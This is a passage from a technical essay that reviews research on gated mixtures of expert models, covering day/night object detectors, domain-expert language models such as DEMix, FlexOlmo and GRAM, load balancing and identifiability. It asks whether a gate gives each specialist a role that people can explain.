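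The weighting even works against specialisation, because it gives more weight to forests that predict well outside their own clusters. The choice of weights had a large effect on error in simulations by Ramchandran and colleagues. With 80 clusters, equal weights made the error 89 per cent larger than that of a single forest trained on all the data, while stacked weights made it 32 per cent smaller. Clusters found by the algorithm also worked better than the true groups that generated the data, apparently because each algorithmic cluster covered a narrower range of inputs. The divisions that help prediction most may therefore not correspond to named groups.

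To prove a theorem about the method, Ramchandran and colleagues analyse simplified forests that output zero for any input outside their own cluster. The system adds the outputs, so only one forest determines each prediction. This is hard gating without a separate gate, because each forest contains the condition for its own use. The practical version also begins by training one forest per cluster, but its forests have no such condition.

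Liu and Zhang's own method, by contrast, has weights that depend on the input but no groups. It measures a model's confidence by how concentrated its predicted probabilities are. It first adds noise to the training data and records each model's usual confidence and how much that confidence varies. For a new input, it computes zᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which model i's confidence exceeds its usual level, and gets the weights by applying the softmax function to the products λzᵢ, where the engineers choose λ. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two models, one two standard deviations more confident than usual and the other at its usual level. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. The method is a gated mixture, and Liu and Zhang report that, in tests on 42 datasets, it outperformed earlier methods of choosing models for each input. A person can state the gate's rule, which is to trust unusually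 confident models, but the rule doesn't give any one model a role, since the inputs on which a model has a high weight may share nothing except the model's confidence. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that a confident model can be wrong.

Dynamic selection chooses classifiers for each input based on their competence near it. It assumes that each classifier is an expert in a different local region, as *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* (2018) states. The system keeps a set of labelled cases, finds those closest to the new input, and measures how well each classifier did on them (*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN*, 2018). One method picks the classifier that was most accurate on those cases. Another, described in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018), keeps every classifier that got all of them right.

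Under this procedure, a model's role by assignment follows its estimated competence. An engineer can say, "The system used A because A was right on six of the seven most similar past cases and B on five." This explains one decision, and someone could dispute it by arguing that the seven cases are not relevant. But the margin is a single case, and the next input will have a different set of neighbours. The procedure also doesn't require a region that anyone can name, and "On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection" warns that results can be only as good as the algorithm that defines the region.

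Yao and colleagues start with models each trained on all the data, and let the stacking weights vary with the input. To show why this can help, they give an example in which an event has probability x, and x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One model always predicts 0.5, and another predicts the square root of x. The square-root model is better on average, but the constant model is better whenever x is between 0.25 and 0.67. So a model that is worse on average can still have a role by competence that takes one line to state. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) applies the method to astronomy, combining three kinds of model with weights that vary smoothly with a star's properties.

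When groups are small, letting the weights vary between them can make noise look like a convincing role for a model. Yao and colleagues combined five models of whether households in Bangladesh with arsenic in their wells wanted to switch to a neighbour's well. When they fitted the weights without any restraint, nearly all were close to 0 or 1, and the weights seemed to depend heavily on whether respondents had a high-school education, which only 7 per cent had. They then used a method that pulls each group's weights towards the overall average, more strongly where there are fewer data. The predictions improved and the weights no longer depended clearly on education, so the evidence for a "model for people with a high-school education" had been mostly chance.

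### The argument for the gated mixture

The case for calling each specialist's role explainable can now be set out as four premises.

1. The weights show how much each model shaped the output.
2. The weights follow a group that a person can name.
3. The model with the high weight is competent on that group.
4. A person can state how that model behaves on the group.

If all four premises are true of the night model, N, an engineer can say that the system relies on N for night images and that N is the best available model for them, and can explain how N turns such an image into a distance. A system can satisfy any one of the premises without satisfying the others.

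Suppose that the weights show each model's share but don't follow a nameable group. The engineer then has an itemised account of each output, much like the account of 10 and 15 metres for the simple average. It helps to locate the source of an error after it happens, but gives no way to predict which model the system will use next. (Even the itemised account needs care, because a model can have a large weight and little effect if another model would have given the same answer.)

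Suppose next that the weights follow a group we can name, but the favoured model is not competent on that group, as with the night model that was worse at night. Someone can correctly predict when the system will use N. The explanation of how the system works is true but doesn't justify the choice, although a listener who hears "night model" will probably assume that it does. Dynamic selection has the reverse problem, because the system has evidence for each choice but nobody can summarise the choices.

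If only the statement of behaviour is missing, the engineer can explain how inputs are divided among the models but not what each model does with them. Pavlitska and colleagues' detectors are close to this case on ordinary day and night images. The explanation gives a reason to prefer one detector and shows a developer which one to inspect.

Every model's behaviour can also be clear without a gate. A boosted ensemble might consist of three short rules, each worth a fixed number of points, which a person could add up by hand. Such an ensemble would be more transparent than a gated mixture of large neural networks. Gated mixtures are therefore not always more interpretable than conventional ensembles, and a fair comparison has to use the same kind of model in both.

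A conventional ensemble can have exact shares, members with measured competence and members with readable rules, but its combining rule cannot include a condition such as "use N at night". Adding a gate to the same models makes it possible to state when each one is used. The condition applies before anyone knows the correct answer, and it covers inputs that the system has not yet seen. With hard gating, an engineer can also tell which inputs a change can affect. If the gate never uses N by day, replacing N leaves every daytime output unchanged, whereas replacing a member of an average may alter all of them. With soft gating, this protection weakens as N's daytime weight grows.

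The condition depends on the gate, a component that an average doesn't have and that can itself be opaque or wrong. If the gate is a neural network, "night" is a person's summary of when the gate changes the weights it gives the models. The network may be responding to something that usually accompanies night, such as lit headlights. It might then choose the day model on a dark road with no other cars, which an engineer relying on the summary would not expect.

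## Specialists trained on known groups

Engineers can remove some of this doubt by choosing the groups first and training one specialist on each. They then know which examples each specialist learned from, even if the gate chooses between specialists using a cue such as headlights. Pavlitska and colleagues built their day and night detectors this way. Their system is a favourable case for the claim that a gate gives each model an explainable role, because the two groups have everyday names and each detector also works alone.

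### A gate over a day detector and a night detector

The photographs come from BDD100K, a collection of driving images, most of them labelled with the time of day. Both specialists are YOLO detectors, which output a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "car" and confidence scores. The researchers trained the two specialists separately, then froze them and trained the gate on day and night images together.

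The gate is a small neural network that takes features from a middle layer of each detector and outputs one weight per detector. The system multiplies each detector's raw output, both positions and scores, by that detector's weight, then converts the results into boxes. Because both detectors often box the same car, a final step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much.

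Pavlitska and colleagues define interpretability as "the ability to attribute detection outcomes to individual experts" and to analyse how the experts' contributions vary with the input. Their main evidence is a plot of the weights on the test images. Each detector gets high weights on its own kind of image, and the day detector also gets most of the weight at dawn and dusk. This gate never received the day and night labels, so it learned this division by reducing detection errors. The researchers interpret the wide spread of weights on undated images as uncertainty about unfamiliar images.

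The spread could have other causes. If the undated images include both day and night scenes, the weights would vary widely across images even if each image's weights were close to 0 and 1. Training also included a penalty that grows as an image's weights approach 0 and 1, to prevent collapse, in which a gate sends nearly all inputs to one model. A weight of 0.7 from this gate may therefore be a compromise between reducing detection errors and reducing the penalty.

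### Accuracy with and without the gate

The table gives the mean average precision for the YOLOv7x detectors, which use a large version of YOLOv7 pretrained on a general collection of photographs. The ensemble pools the boxes from the same two detectors and merges those that overlap. The equal-weight version keeps the mixture's design but replaces the gate's output with a weight of one half for each detector.

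| System | All images | Day | Night | Dawn and dusk | Undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model trained on day and night images | 59.66 | 60.82 | 57.08 | 60.08 | 78.78 |
| Mixture with learned gate | 58.95 | 60.82 | 55.04 | 59.39 | 74.38 |
| Ensemble | 58.69 | 60.54 | 54.26 | 59.48 | 77.80 |
| Day detector alone | 57.66 | 60.47 | 50.40 | 58.94 | 76.26 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 56.69 | 57.34 | 54.14 | 57.75 | 73.31 |
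| Night detector alone | 52.21 | 51.26 | 54.79 | 52.30 | 67.81 |

The learned gate beats equal weights by 2.26 points, but it beats the ensemble, which doesn't use a gate either, by only 0.26. The smaller gap is probably the better estimate of what the gate adds. Pavlitska and colleagues present the larger gap as evidence for the gate, but equal weights do worse than the day detector alone, possibly because the system halves the raw box positions along with the scores.

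The mixture scored higher overall than the ensemble in all eight versions of the system, by 0.13 to 1.15 points, but the ensemble scored higher on undated images in all eight. The paper nevertheless states that the mixture matches or slightly exceeds the ensemble on undated images, and one of its tables lists a gain there for the YOLOv7x version, which the scores above contradict. A single detector trained on all the data beat the mixture overall in seven of the eight versions, with half the parameters. An engineer who picks the mixture for its roles therefore usually loses a little accuracy, 0.71 points in the version above.

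The researchers write that gates trained on the day and night labels did worse than gates left free to reduce detection errors, under every balancing penalty they tried, and suggest that coarse labels keep a gate from using finer visual cues. Their scores support this in only one of five comparisons, where the best free gate reached 58.95 and the best label-trained gate 58.71. In the other four, the label-trained gate was ahead by 0.14 to 0.23 points. With one score per setting and differences this small, the evidence for their explanation is thin. The small differences are good news for anyone who wants an explainable gate, because using weights that estimate the time of day lowered the score by at most about a quarter of a point.

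### Which detector produced a box

The weights apply to a whole image, but an engineer investigating an accident will usually ask about one box. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights multiply the final confidence scores. The gate gives the day detector a weight of 0.6 and the night detector 0.4, and they box the same pedestrian with scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The weighted scores are 0.30 and 0.36, so suppression keeps the night detector's box and deletes the other. An engineer who relied on the weights would give the day detector most of the credit for a box that came from the night detector.

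Pavlitska and colleagues criticise ensembles because suppression discards overlapping boxes without recording which detector produced them. Their own mixture passes its boxes through the same kind of step. In either system, a programmer could store the detector's name with each box. An ensemble with such records would satisfy the first half of their definition, and counting each detector's surviving boxes by day and by night would satisfy much of the second.

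The researchers compare the two detectors' boxes. On an average night image, both detectors found the same 14.78 objects and agreed on the class. The night detector alone found another 3.29 and the day detector alone found 3.90, so even at night the day detector produced more of the unshared boxes. These counts don't show which boxes were correct. Some of the day detector's extra boxes may be pedestrians that the night detector missed, and others may be reflections. Its lower precision at night suggests a good number of false alarms, but confirming that would require checking these particular boxes against the correct answers. Since the detectors agree on about two thirds of all the boxes, removing either one would often leave the result much the same.

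Pavlitska and colleagues did not test whether any of this helps people. A fair test would be to show engineers a set of detection errors and ask them which detector to repair. One group would see the mixture's weights, and the other would see an ensemble's boxes, each labelled with the detector that produced it.

### The highway and city specialists

The same group had earlier used this design for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or sky. One specialist learned from 6,132 images of highways and the other from 6,132 images of city streets. In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) tested several mixtures of the two on familiar scenes and on 1,421 ambiguous ones of a kind missing from the training data. Here all the mixtures were more accurate than both the ensemble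 and a single model trained on both sets of images.

They also checked whether the weights reveal that a scene is unfamiliar. Their measure was the entropy of the gate,

H(x) = −[w₁(x) log₂ w₁(x) + w₂(x) log₂ w₂(x)]

The entropy of the gate's weights, in bits, equals 1 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.47 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights reflected uncertainty, their entropy would be higher on ambiguous scenes than on familiar ones, but the researchers found almost no difference. This counts against reading the detector gate's broad weights as a sign of uncertainty, although the two gates had different tasks and training. The mixture's predictions were more informative than the weights. On ambiguous scenes, uncertainty estimates from those predictions were better calibrated than the ensemble's on nearly every measure.

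### Weighting language models by domain

Text collections usually record where each document came from, so researchers can use the source as the group, which they call a domain. A user's text often arrives without such a label. The system then has to estimate the domain from the context, meaning the text so far:

p(d | context) ∝ p_d(context) p(d).

Here p_d(context) is the probability that the specialist for domain d gave to the context, and p(d) is the domain's prior probability. Dividing each product p(d) p_d(context) by the sum of these products over all domains gives each specialist's responsibility for the context. The system uses these responsibilities as mixing weights for the next token.

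Suppose a legal and a medical specialist start with equal priors, and the legal one gives each word of a text 1.05 times the probability that the medical one does. After 10 words the ratio is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 and the legal specialist's weight is 0.62. After 100 words the ratio is 131 and the weight is 0.99. A weight of 0.99 can therefore result from a slight advantage on each word of a long text. This gate has no trained parameters of its own, and its rule is easy to state. It weights each specialist by its prior and by how well it has predicted the text so far. A specialist's role by assignment therefore reflects its competence on the preceding text, which a gate trained only on labels does not guarantee.

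In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) introduced this weighting for domain experts inside a Transformer. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight parallel ones, one for each source of text, including US court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. In training, a document's label alone determined which expert processed it, while all experts shared the attention layers and word embeddings. Each expert was the best of the eight on its own source.

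The weights did not match the domain labels exactly. After about 100,000 tokens of Reddit comments, the estimated weights were around 80 per cent Reddit, 11 per cent general web text and 8 per cent news. Computer code, which was not among the training domains, went mostly to the web-text expert. This makes sense because web text is so varied, but few people would have predicted it from the expert's name.

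The researchers measured accuracy by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as unsure about the next token as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely ones, so lower is better. On eight unfamiliar sources, a simple average of the experts' predictions had a perplexity of 20.1 in the largest model. Domain weights with equal priors reduced it to 18.7, and priors estimated from a sample of similar text reduced it to 17.0. The gate clearly improves on fixed weights here, but even its best result is barely better than the 17.1 reached by an ordinary model trained on equal amounts of each source. The best prior also varies between systems. *HDEE* (2025), which reuses the method and trains separate language models of different kinds for different domains, got its best results with equal priors.

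### Separate models and a test of the grouping

DEMix's experts still share layers. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained complete language models instead. They first trained a "seed" model on a broad corpus, then copied it once per domain and continued training each copy on that domain alone. The finished specialists share no parameters, and the method weights their predictions by the domain posterior.

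Their most useful experiment changes only how the text is grouped. They pooled the text from all eight domains, divided it at random into eight parts and repeated the procedure. With the largest models, of 1.3 billion parameters each, the domain specialists together had a perplexity of 14.6 over sixteen sources, half of them not used in training. The random-split models had 18.9, and a single model trained with the same computing budget had 16.3. Both mixtures had the same number and size of models, so the named domains account for the gain. The detector study has no such control, but training two detectors on random halves of the day and night images would supply one.

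Li and colleagues also tested the system with only the most probable specialist for each source. Its perplexity on the eight training domains was 13.8, compared with 13.0 for the full mixture and 14.2 for the single model. "The system uses the legal model for court opinions" is thus a simplified description of the full mixture, but it would also be a workable design, with moderately lower accuracy.

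### FlexOlmo and its successors

In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), a language model project led by the Allen Institute for AI, each group corresponds to a data owner who may not want to hand the data over. The starting point is a model trained on public text. Each owner copies that model's feed-forward blocks and trains the copy on private data alongside the original blocks, which stay frozen, as do the attention layers. The owner also trains a vector for the router. This vector starts as the average embedding (a numerical summary of meaning) of sample documents from the owner's data. Combining the experts then requires no joint training, because the router just collects their vectors. In each layer, the router scores every token against these vectors and activates four of the eight experts.

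The router no longer uses the domain posterior, and its choices are harder to summarise. Mathematical text tends to activate the maths expert, but the public expert is also often active, and the combination changes from layer to layer.

The combined model averaged 52.4 on the researchers' tests, against 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for a Branch-Train-Merge system limited to two specialists at a time. Most of the experts also had a role by competence. When the public model and the seven experts were tested individually, the maths expert was best at maths, the code expert at code and the creative-writing expert at poems. The Reddit expert was not the best on any of the eleven groups of tests. Its name correctly gives the source of its data but is misleading about what it learned, because the researchers had rewritten the Reddit posts as academic exam questions before training.

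Testing an expert on its own is questionable here because each one learned to work beside the public expert. *FlexMoRE* (2026) therefore re-tests six of them in pairs with the public expert, on the grounds that this matches how they are trained and used. Because an expert's competence depends on this pairing, a poor score in isolation may be a weak indicator of its value to the whole system.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They added experts for maths, code, tool use and safety one after another to a model that could already hold a conversation. Adding the code expert raised the code score from 20.2 to 48.1, and adding the tool-use expert raised the tool-use score from 19.9 to 45.8. The other scores changed far less. Replacing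 the code expert with a newer one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other score by more than 1.9. Judged by their effects, these experts have clear roles that match their names.

The roles are much less clear for any single token. The system normally runs all five experts, including the original model's, and scores 56.2 on maths. When the researchers let it use only the highest-weighted expert, the score fell to 12.2, below the original model's 23.6. Either the router often ranks some other expert first on mathematical text, or the maths expert works poorly without the others. The score alone can't settle which, but in both cases the system does not simply hand maths problems to one specialist.

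Experts can be separable without fixed domains. *EMO* (2026) only requires all tokens in a document to choose from the same pool of experts, and groups form during training. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowers performance by about one percentage point. A person must still work out afterwards what each group is for, as with the language models that Gururangan and others trained on automatically discovered clusters.

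### Removing a domain

If a specialist holds what the system learned from a domain, removing it should make predictions there worse. Gururangan and colleagues switched off each DEMix expert in turn and tested the model on that expert's domain. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, nearly as high as the 30.6 for models retrained without the domain. For court opinions, perplexity was 8.9 with the expert, 20.9 without it and 22.7 after retraining. The researchers point out that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model forgets the domain, because the shared layers also learned from its text.

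The specialists in a finished Branch-Train-Merge system share no layers, but each starts with what the seed model had learned. When the seed had been trained on all eight domains, removing the relevant specialist raised average perplexity from 17.2 to 26.6. With a seed trained only on JavaScript code, removal raised it from 19.2 to 32.8. Li and colleagues guarantee forgetting only if the seed corpus did not contain the domain, and note that other domains may overlap with the removed one. Developers face a trade-off, because the seed that made removal most effective also made the complete system least accurate.

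FlexOlmo's frozen layers make removal more reliable, since a private dataset affects only its owner's blocks and router vector. Removing the news expert made the model worse at generating news and hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. The later system by Morrison and colleagues loses part of this protection because it unfreezes common layers during some stages and averages the results. Deleting its maths expert would therefore leave traces of that expert's training in the average. The same problem arises with the merged models in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026), which recommends keeping the full average only when perfect unlearning is unnecessary.

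GRAM, the method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), is designed mainly to make modules removable. It adds a small module for each sensitive domain, such as virology, to a core that is always active. GRAM has no router. Labels determine which module learns from which text, and after training the operator switches modules on or off according to what a user may access. It is not a gated mixture in the usual sense, because the user's permissions set the mixing weights instead of the input. Anyone can say when the system uses the virology module, because a person decided when it should be on.

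Roland and colleagues tested whether removing a module also removes its knowledge by comparing GRAM with separate models that never saw the restricted text. Their score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss, so a low score on a removed topic is good. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and the separate models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and the separate models 0.65. With real text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, removal again came close to never having trained on the data, even after a small amount of further training intended to restore the knowledge. This result does not guarantee that removal will work, because about half of the specialised batches in that experiment also updated the core.

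Known groups rarely come with complete labels. When the researchers hid half of the labels, GRAM's average score on removed domains was 0.60, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.85 because unlabelled sensitive text had slipped through. The researchers think GRAM scored lower probably because a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. They warn that capabilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method. For example, making vaccines requires some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons, and a module labelled "virology" would hold both.

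## Specialists that divide the work during training

GRAM's developers know which topics they want to separate, but often nobody knows which groups the data contain. In that case, engineers train the gate and the specialists together, and the specialists come to divide the work during training. How they divide it depends partly on the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

### Two ways to measure the error

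Let y be the correct output, fᵢ the output of specialist i, gᵢ its mixing weight and F the blended output, Σ gᵢfᵢ. The blended loss is

L_blend = (y − Σ gᵢfᵢ)²,

and the competitive loss is

L_comp = Σ gᵢ(y − fᵢ)².

Jacobs and colleagues introduced the competitive loss in 1991 because they expected the blended loss to spread each case over many specialists. Suppose a car is 24 metres away, the day model's estimate is 20, the night model's is 30, and the weights are equal. The blend is 25 metres, which is 1 metre too high, so training on the blended loss lowers both estimates, even though the day model's is already too low. Training on the competitive loss raises the day model's estimate and lowers the night model's, because that loss compares each estimate with the true distance.

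The derivatives show the same difference:

∂L_blend/∂fᵢ = −2gᵢ(y − F)  and  ∂L_comp/∂fᵢ = −2gᵢ(y − fᵢ).

Under the blended loss, each specialist has to correct whatever error the others leave, because F contains the outputs of all the specialists. Under the competitive loss, the others can affect the size of a specialist's correction through the gate, but not its direction.

The losses also train the gate differently. If the two estimates stay fixed, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a blend of exactly 24 metres and a blended loss of zero, although neither specialist is right. The competitive loss at those weights is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24, and it falls to 16 if the gate gives the day model all the weight. In general,

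L_comp = L_blend + Σ gᵢ(fᵢ − F)².

The last term measures how much the specialists sharing an input disagree. Training can remove it by giving one specialist all the weight, which separates their roles, but it can also remove it by making the specialists agree, without separating their roles. The competitive loss therefore favours separate roles but doesn't guarantee them.

For their vowel experiments, Jacobs and colleagues used a third loss that worked better, −log Σ gᵢ exp(−(y − fᵢ)²/2). It scales each specialist's correction by its responsibility instead of its mixing weight. If two specialists have equal weights and miss by 1 and 3 units, the worse one receives three times as much correction under the competitive loss. Under the third loss, their responsibilities are 0.98 and 0.02, so the better one receives about 18 times as much correction, and a small early lead can grow into a specialism.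 In the vowel runs, all the specialists first moved towards the same compromise boundary, then separated once some of them began to receive more error from one pair of vowels. Every run with four or eight specialists ended with only two or three in use.

### An early direct test

In *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks*, Krishnamurthy and Watkins (2021) examined whether training the gate and specialists together divides the work in a way that people can use. They define interpretability as the ability to attribute errors to the gate or to a specialist when debugging. They expect this to be possible if the gate divides the inputs by a natural rule, such as sending certain classes to one specialist, or if the specialists learn non-overlapping parts of the task.

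Their first problem had six classes, each a cloud of points on a plane. With the blended loss, two linear specialists and a linear gate divided the classes cleanly. The gate split the plane along a straight line, and each class went entirely to one specialist. Over repeated runs, the blended version did this every time and the competitive version did not, which is the opposite of what the 1991 argument predicts.

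The type of task may explain the reversal. The 2021 paper gives the blended loss as a squared error, but later slides by Krishnamurthy, *Towards Interpretability and Transferability in Mixture of Experts*, include a version with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The cross-entropy of a blend of class probabilities is −log Σ gᵢpᵢ(y | x), where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that specialist i gives to the correct class. This has the same form as the third loss from 1991, so it also scales corrections by responsibility. If the toy experiment used cross-entropy, its "blended" loss already made the specialists compete.

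The clean division did not carry over to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Krishnamurthy and Watkins trained five small specialists and a gate on about 10,000 images, again with the blended loss. The system classified well, but the gate used only three specialists and sent most images to one of them. It divided the sevens and the nines between two specialists. The researchers then mixed six kinds of clothing with six digits, expecting the gate at least to keep clothes and digits apart, but it sent both sandals and fours to the same specialist.

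Krishnamurthy, Watkins and Gärtner (2023), in *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether a clean division of the digits was harder to learn or less accurate. They trained each of five specialists on one pair of digits, such as 0 and 1, froze them, and then trained a gate on top. The gate learned to send each digit to the right specialist. They then froze this gate and a gate trained jointly with its specialists, and trained a new set of specialists under each. The test error was 8 per cent with the clean division and 12 per cent with the jointly learned one. On the combined clothes and digits data, the errors were 10 and 15 per cent.

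So a better division existed and the gate could represent it, but joint training had not produced it. The lower error is weaker evidence that a clean division itself improves accuracy, because the clean version used five specialists and the other used three. A clean division also isn't always a natural one. "Zero and seven", a pair from the follow-up, is easy to state but isn't a familiar category, and the gate learned several other sets of pairs just as easily.

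Krishnamurthy and Watkins suspect that specialists that learn quickly at the start take most of the data. They tested this on the toy problem by giving one of two linear specialists a higher learning rate. Averaged over ten runs, the faster specialist received more of the examples throughout training, leaving the slower one too few to catch up. The underlying difficulty, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), is that each specialist's weighted training set keeps changing depending on all the others. An early advantage can also last. In the language models of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, fewer than a quarter of tokens changed their highest-ranked expert between training steps 400 and 600.

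### A larger test with known rules

Real images have no agreed correct way to divide them among specialists, so it is hard to measure how far a gate's division is from ideal. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) avoids this problem by generating data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random inputs and a label for the rule that combines them into the answer. The experiments used between 2 and 32 rules and always as many specialists as rules, so in a perfect division each specialist would handle a different rule.

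Across about 20,000 trained models, systems that the researchers had wired to follow the perfect division were usually the most accurate, especially when there were many rules. Jointly trained systems often failed to find that division, even when the gate received only the rule's label and had to learn only which specialist goes with which label. The failure became worse as the number of rules grew, and a shortage of examples cannot explain it, because every training step used fresh data. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) found a similar gap in language models, where a router built from known domains outperformed every learned routing method tested.

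The jointly trained systems still tended to beat single networks, usually by a small margin. A mixture that outperforms a single model therefore does not necessarily have specialists with separate roles.

### One model does everything, or the gate does

Krishnamurthy and Watkins describe two extreme failures, which Krishnamurthy's slides call the "trivial gate" and "trivial experts". A trivial gate sends every input to the same specialist. In this complete collapse, the system is a single model with unused parts. The gate's weights are perfectly predictable, but they don't help an engineer locate an error.

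With trivial experts, each specialist returns the same class whatever the input. Suppose there are three classes and specialist i always gives class i a probability of 1. The blended output is then

F(x) = g₁(x)(1, 0, 0) + g₂(x)(0, 1, 0) + g₃(x)(0, 0, 1) = (g₁(x), g₂(x), g₃(x)),

so the mixing weights are the predictions and the gate is the classifier. Each specialist has a perfect role by rule, such as "always answer seven", and no specialist could be easier to explain. The gate, however, now has to recognise sevens, and if it is an opaque neural network, the system is as opaque as a single network would be. Every mistake is the gate's.

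Mutual information, a common measure of specialisation, does not detect this failure. Written I(E; Y), it measures how much the class reveals about which specialist the gate selects. Krishnamurthy and colleagues take a high value as a sign of a good division, but they note that it is also high when each specialist handles a single class and the gate does all the classification. To rule out trivial specialists, an engineer has to check that each specialist's answers vary over the inputs it receives.

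### Balancing the load

The usual remedy for collapse is to add a penalty for uneven use. For a batch of inputs, let Iᵢ be the total weight that specialist i receives. A common penalty, which Shazeer and colleagues proposed in 2017, is

w × (standard deviation of the Iᵢ / mean of the Iᵢ)²,

where the engineers choose its strength w. It equals zero when all the totals are equal. But the totals contain no information about which inputs went where, as a batch of two day images and two night images shows. H_s is the average entropy of the weights for one image, and H_u is the entropy of the weights averaged over the batch, both in bits.

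| What the gate does | Total weights | Penalty | H_s | H_u | Mutual information with time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day images to D, night images to N | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One day and one night image to each | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Every image half to D, half to N | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every image to D | 4 and 0 | w | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty rules out only the case in the last row. Mittal and colleagues make the same point with random gates, which use all the specialists equally but produce no specialisation.

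Balancing can make it harder to name what each specialist does when the natural groups differ in size. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs show daytime scenes. Equal use gives each of two specialists 50 photographs, so a specialist that takes all 20 night photographs must also take 30 daytime ones, which are three fifths of its inputs. Balancing also splits groups when there are more specialists than groups. If 15 specialists share ten equally common digits, each specialist receives less than 7 per cent of the images, but each digit makes up 10 per cent, so the gate has to send images of every digit to at least two specialists.

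With balancing, the gate in the 2021 experiments used the MNIST specialists much more evenly, but it still split the sevens between specialists 1 and 2 and the twos between specialists 2 and 3. The follow-up tested 20 specialists on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Balancing raised the effective number of specialists in use overall from about 2 to about 16, but it also raised the effective number sharing a typical image from about 1.2 to 2.2, and the error rose from 46.0 to 48.3 per cent. These effective numbers are calculated from entropy, with H bits counted as 2ᴴ equally used specialists.

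Mutual information between specialist and class also rose, from 0.97 to 4.18 bits, close to the maximum of 4.32 for 20 specialists. The class now predicted the gate's choice of specialist much better, so balancing can help give a specialist a role by assignment. Describing that role might still require a list of classes, and the heavier sharing makes it harder to attribute an error to one specialist.

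Krishnamurthy and colleagues propose a different penalty, which encourages the gate to send similar images to the same specialist and dissimilar images to different ones. On MNIST, with 15 specialists available, the gate used only some of them under this penalty but all of them under the balancing penalty. On CIFAR-100, the new penalty gave an error of 45.7 per cent, about the same as with no penalty, but overall use was equivalent to only 2.4 specialists. They also tried giving the gate the specialists' internal calculations as input. Combined with balancing, this gave the lowest error on CIFAR-100, 44.7 per cent, but it requires running every specialist on every image.

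Better division does not always improve accuracy. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studied an emotion-recognition system that sometimes used its seven sub-networks so unevenly that fewer than two were effectively in use. Changing the gate's input more than doubled the entropy of sub-network use and made the choice of sub-network depend on the emotion, but did not detectably improve accuracy. This result comes from a single benchmark, but it means that engineers who want separate roles may have to measure them directly, because accuracy may not change when roles appear.

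### When the data determine the specialists

Even a clean division might be one of several that fit equally well. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Swapping two specialists along with their gate scores only reorders the terms of the sum, so every prediction stays the same. Five specialists can be ordered in 120 ways. The label "Specialist 3" is therefore meaningless outside one trained system, and anyone comparing two runs must first match up their specialists. Adding the same amount to every gate score also leaves the predictions unchanged, so statisticians usually fix one specialist's gate parameters at zero, as *Revisiting Incremental Stochastic Majorization-Minimization Algorithms with Applications to Mixture of Experts* (2026) does.

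A mixture is identifiable if its output probabilities determine its parameters, apart from the order of the specialists and a shift in the gate parameters. *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (2023) proves this for mixtures with a softmax gate in which each specialist predicts a bell curve centred on a linear function of the input. If two such mixtures give the same probability to every outcome for every input, they have the same number of specialists and the same mixing weights, and their gate parameters differ only by a shift. *Mixture of partially linear experts* (2024) proves identifiability up to reordering for specialists that are linear in some inputs and follow a flexible curve in another. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) covers more general specialists under extra conditions, one of which is that the differences between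 the specialists' gate coefficients are all distinct.

These theorems compare complete probability distributions, which contain more information than a blended prediction (very different specialists can blend to the same output). They also assume unlimited data. With limited data, the system as a whole can be learned well even when its individual specialists are learned badly. *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo, 2024) analyses mixtures fitted by minimising the squared error of the blended prediction. The error of the whole function shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The error of linear specialists shrinks more slowly than any power of n, and possibly only as 1/log n. At a rate of 1/log n, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from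 a thousand to a million.

The cause is an interaction between gate and specialist. Before normalisation, a linear specialist contributes

exp(βx)(ax + b),

where β belongs to the gate and a and b to the specialist. Differentiating with respect to a gives x exp(βx), and so does differentiating with respect to both β and b. A change in the specialist's slope can therefore look like a combined change in the gate and the specialist's intercept. Networks with common curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid, mostly avoid this problem, and their errors shrink at a rate between 1/n^¼ and 1/√n. The result is awkward for explainable roles, because linear specialists are among the easiest for a person to read.

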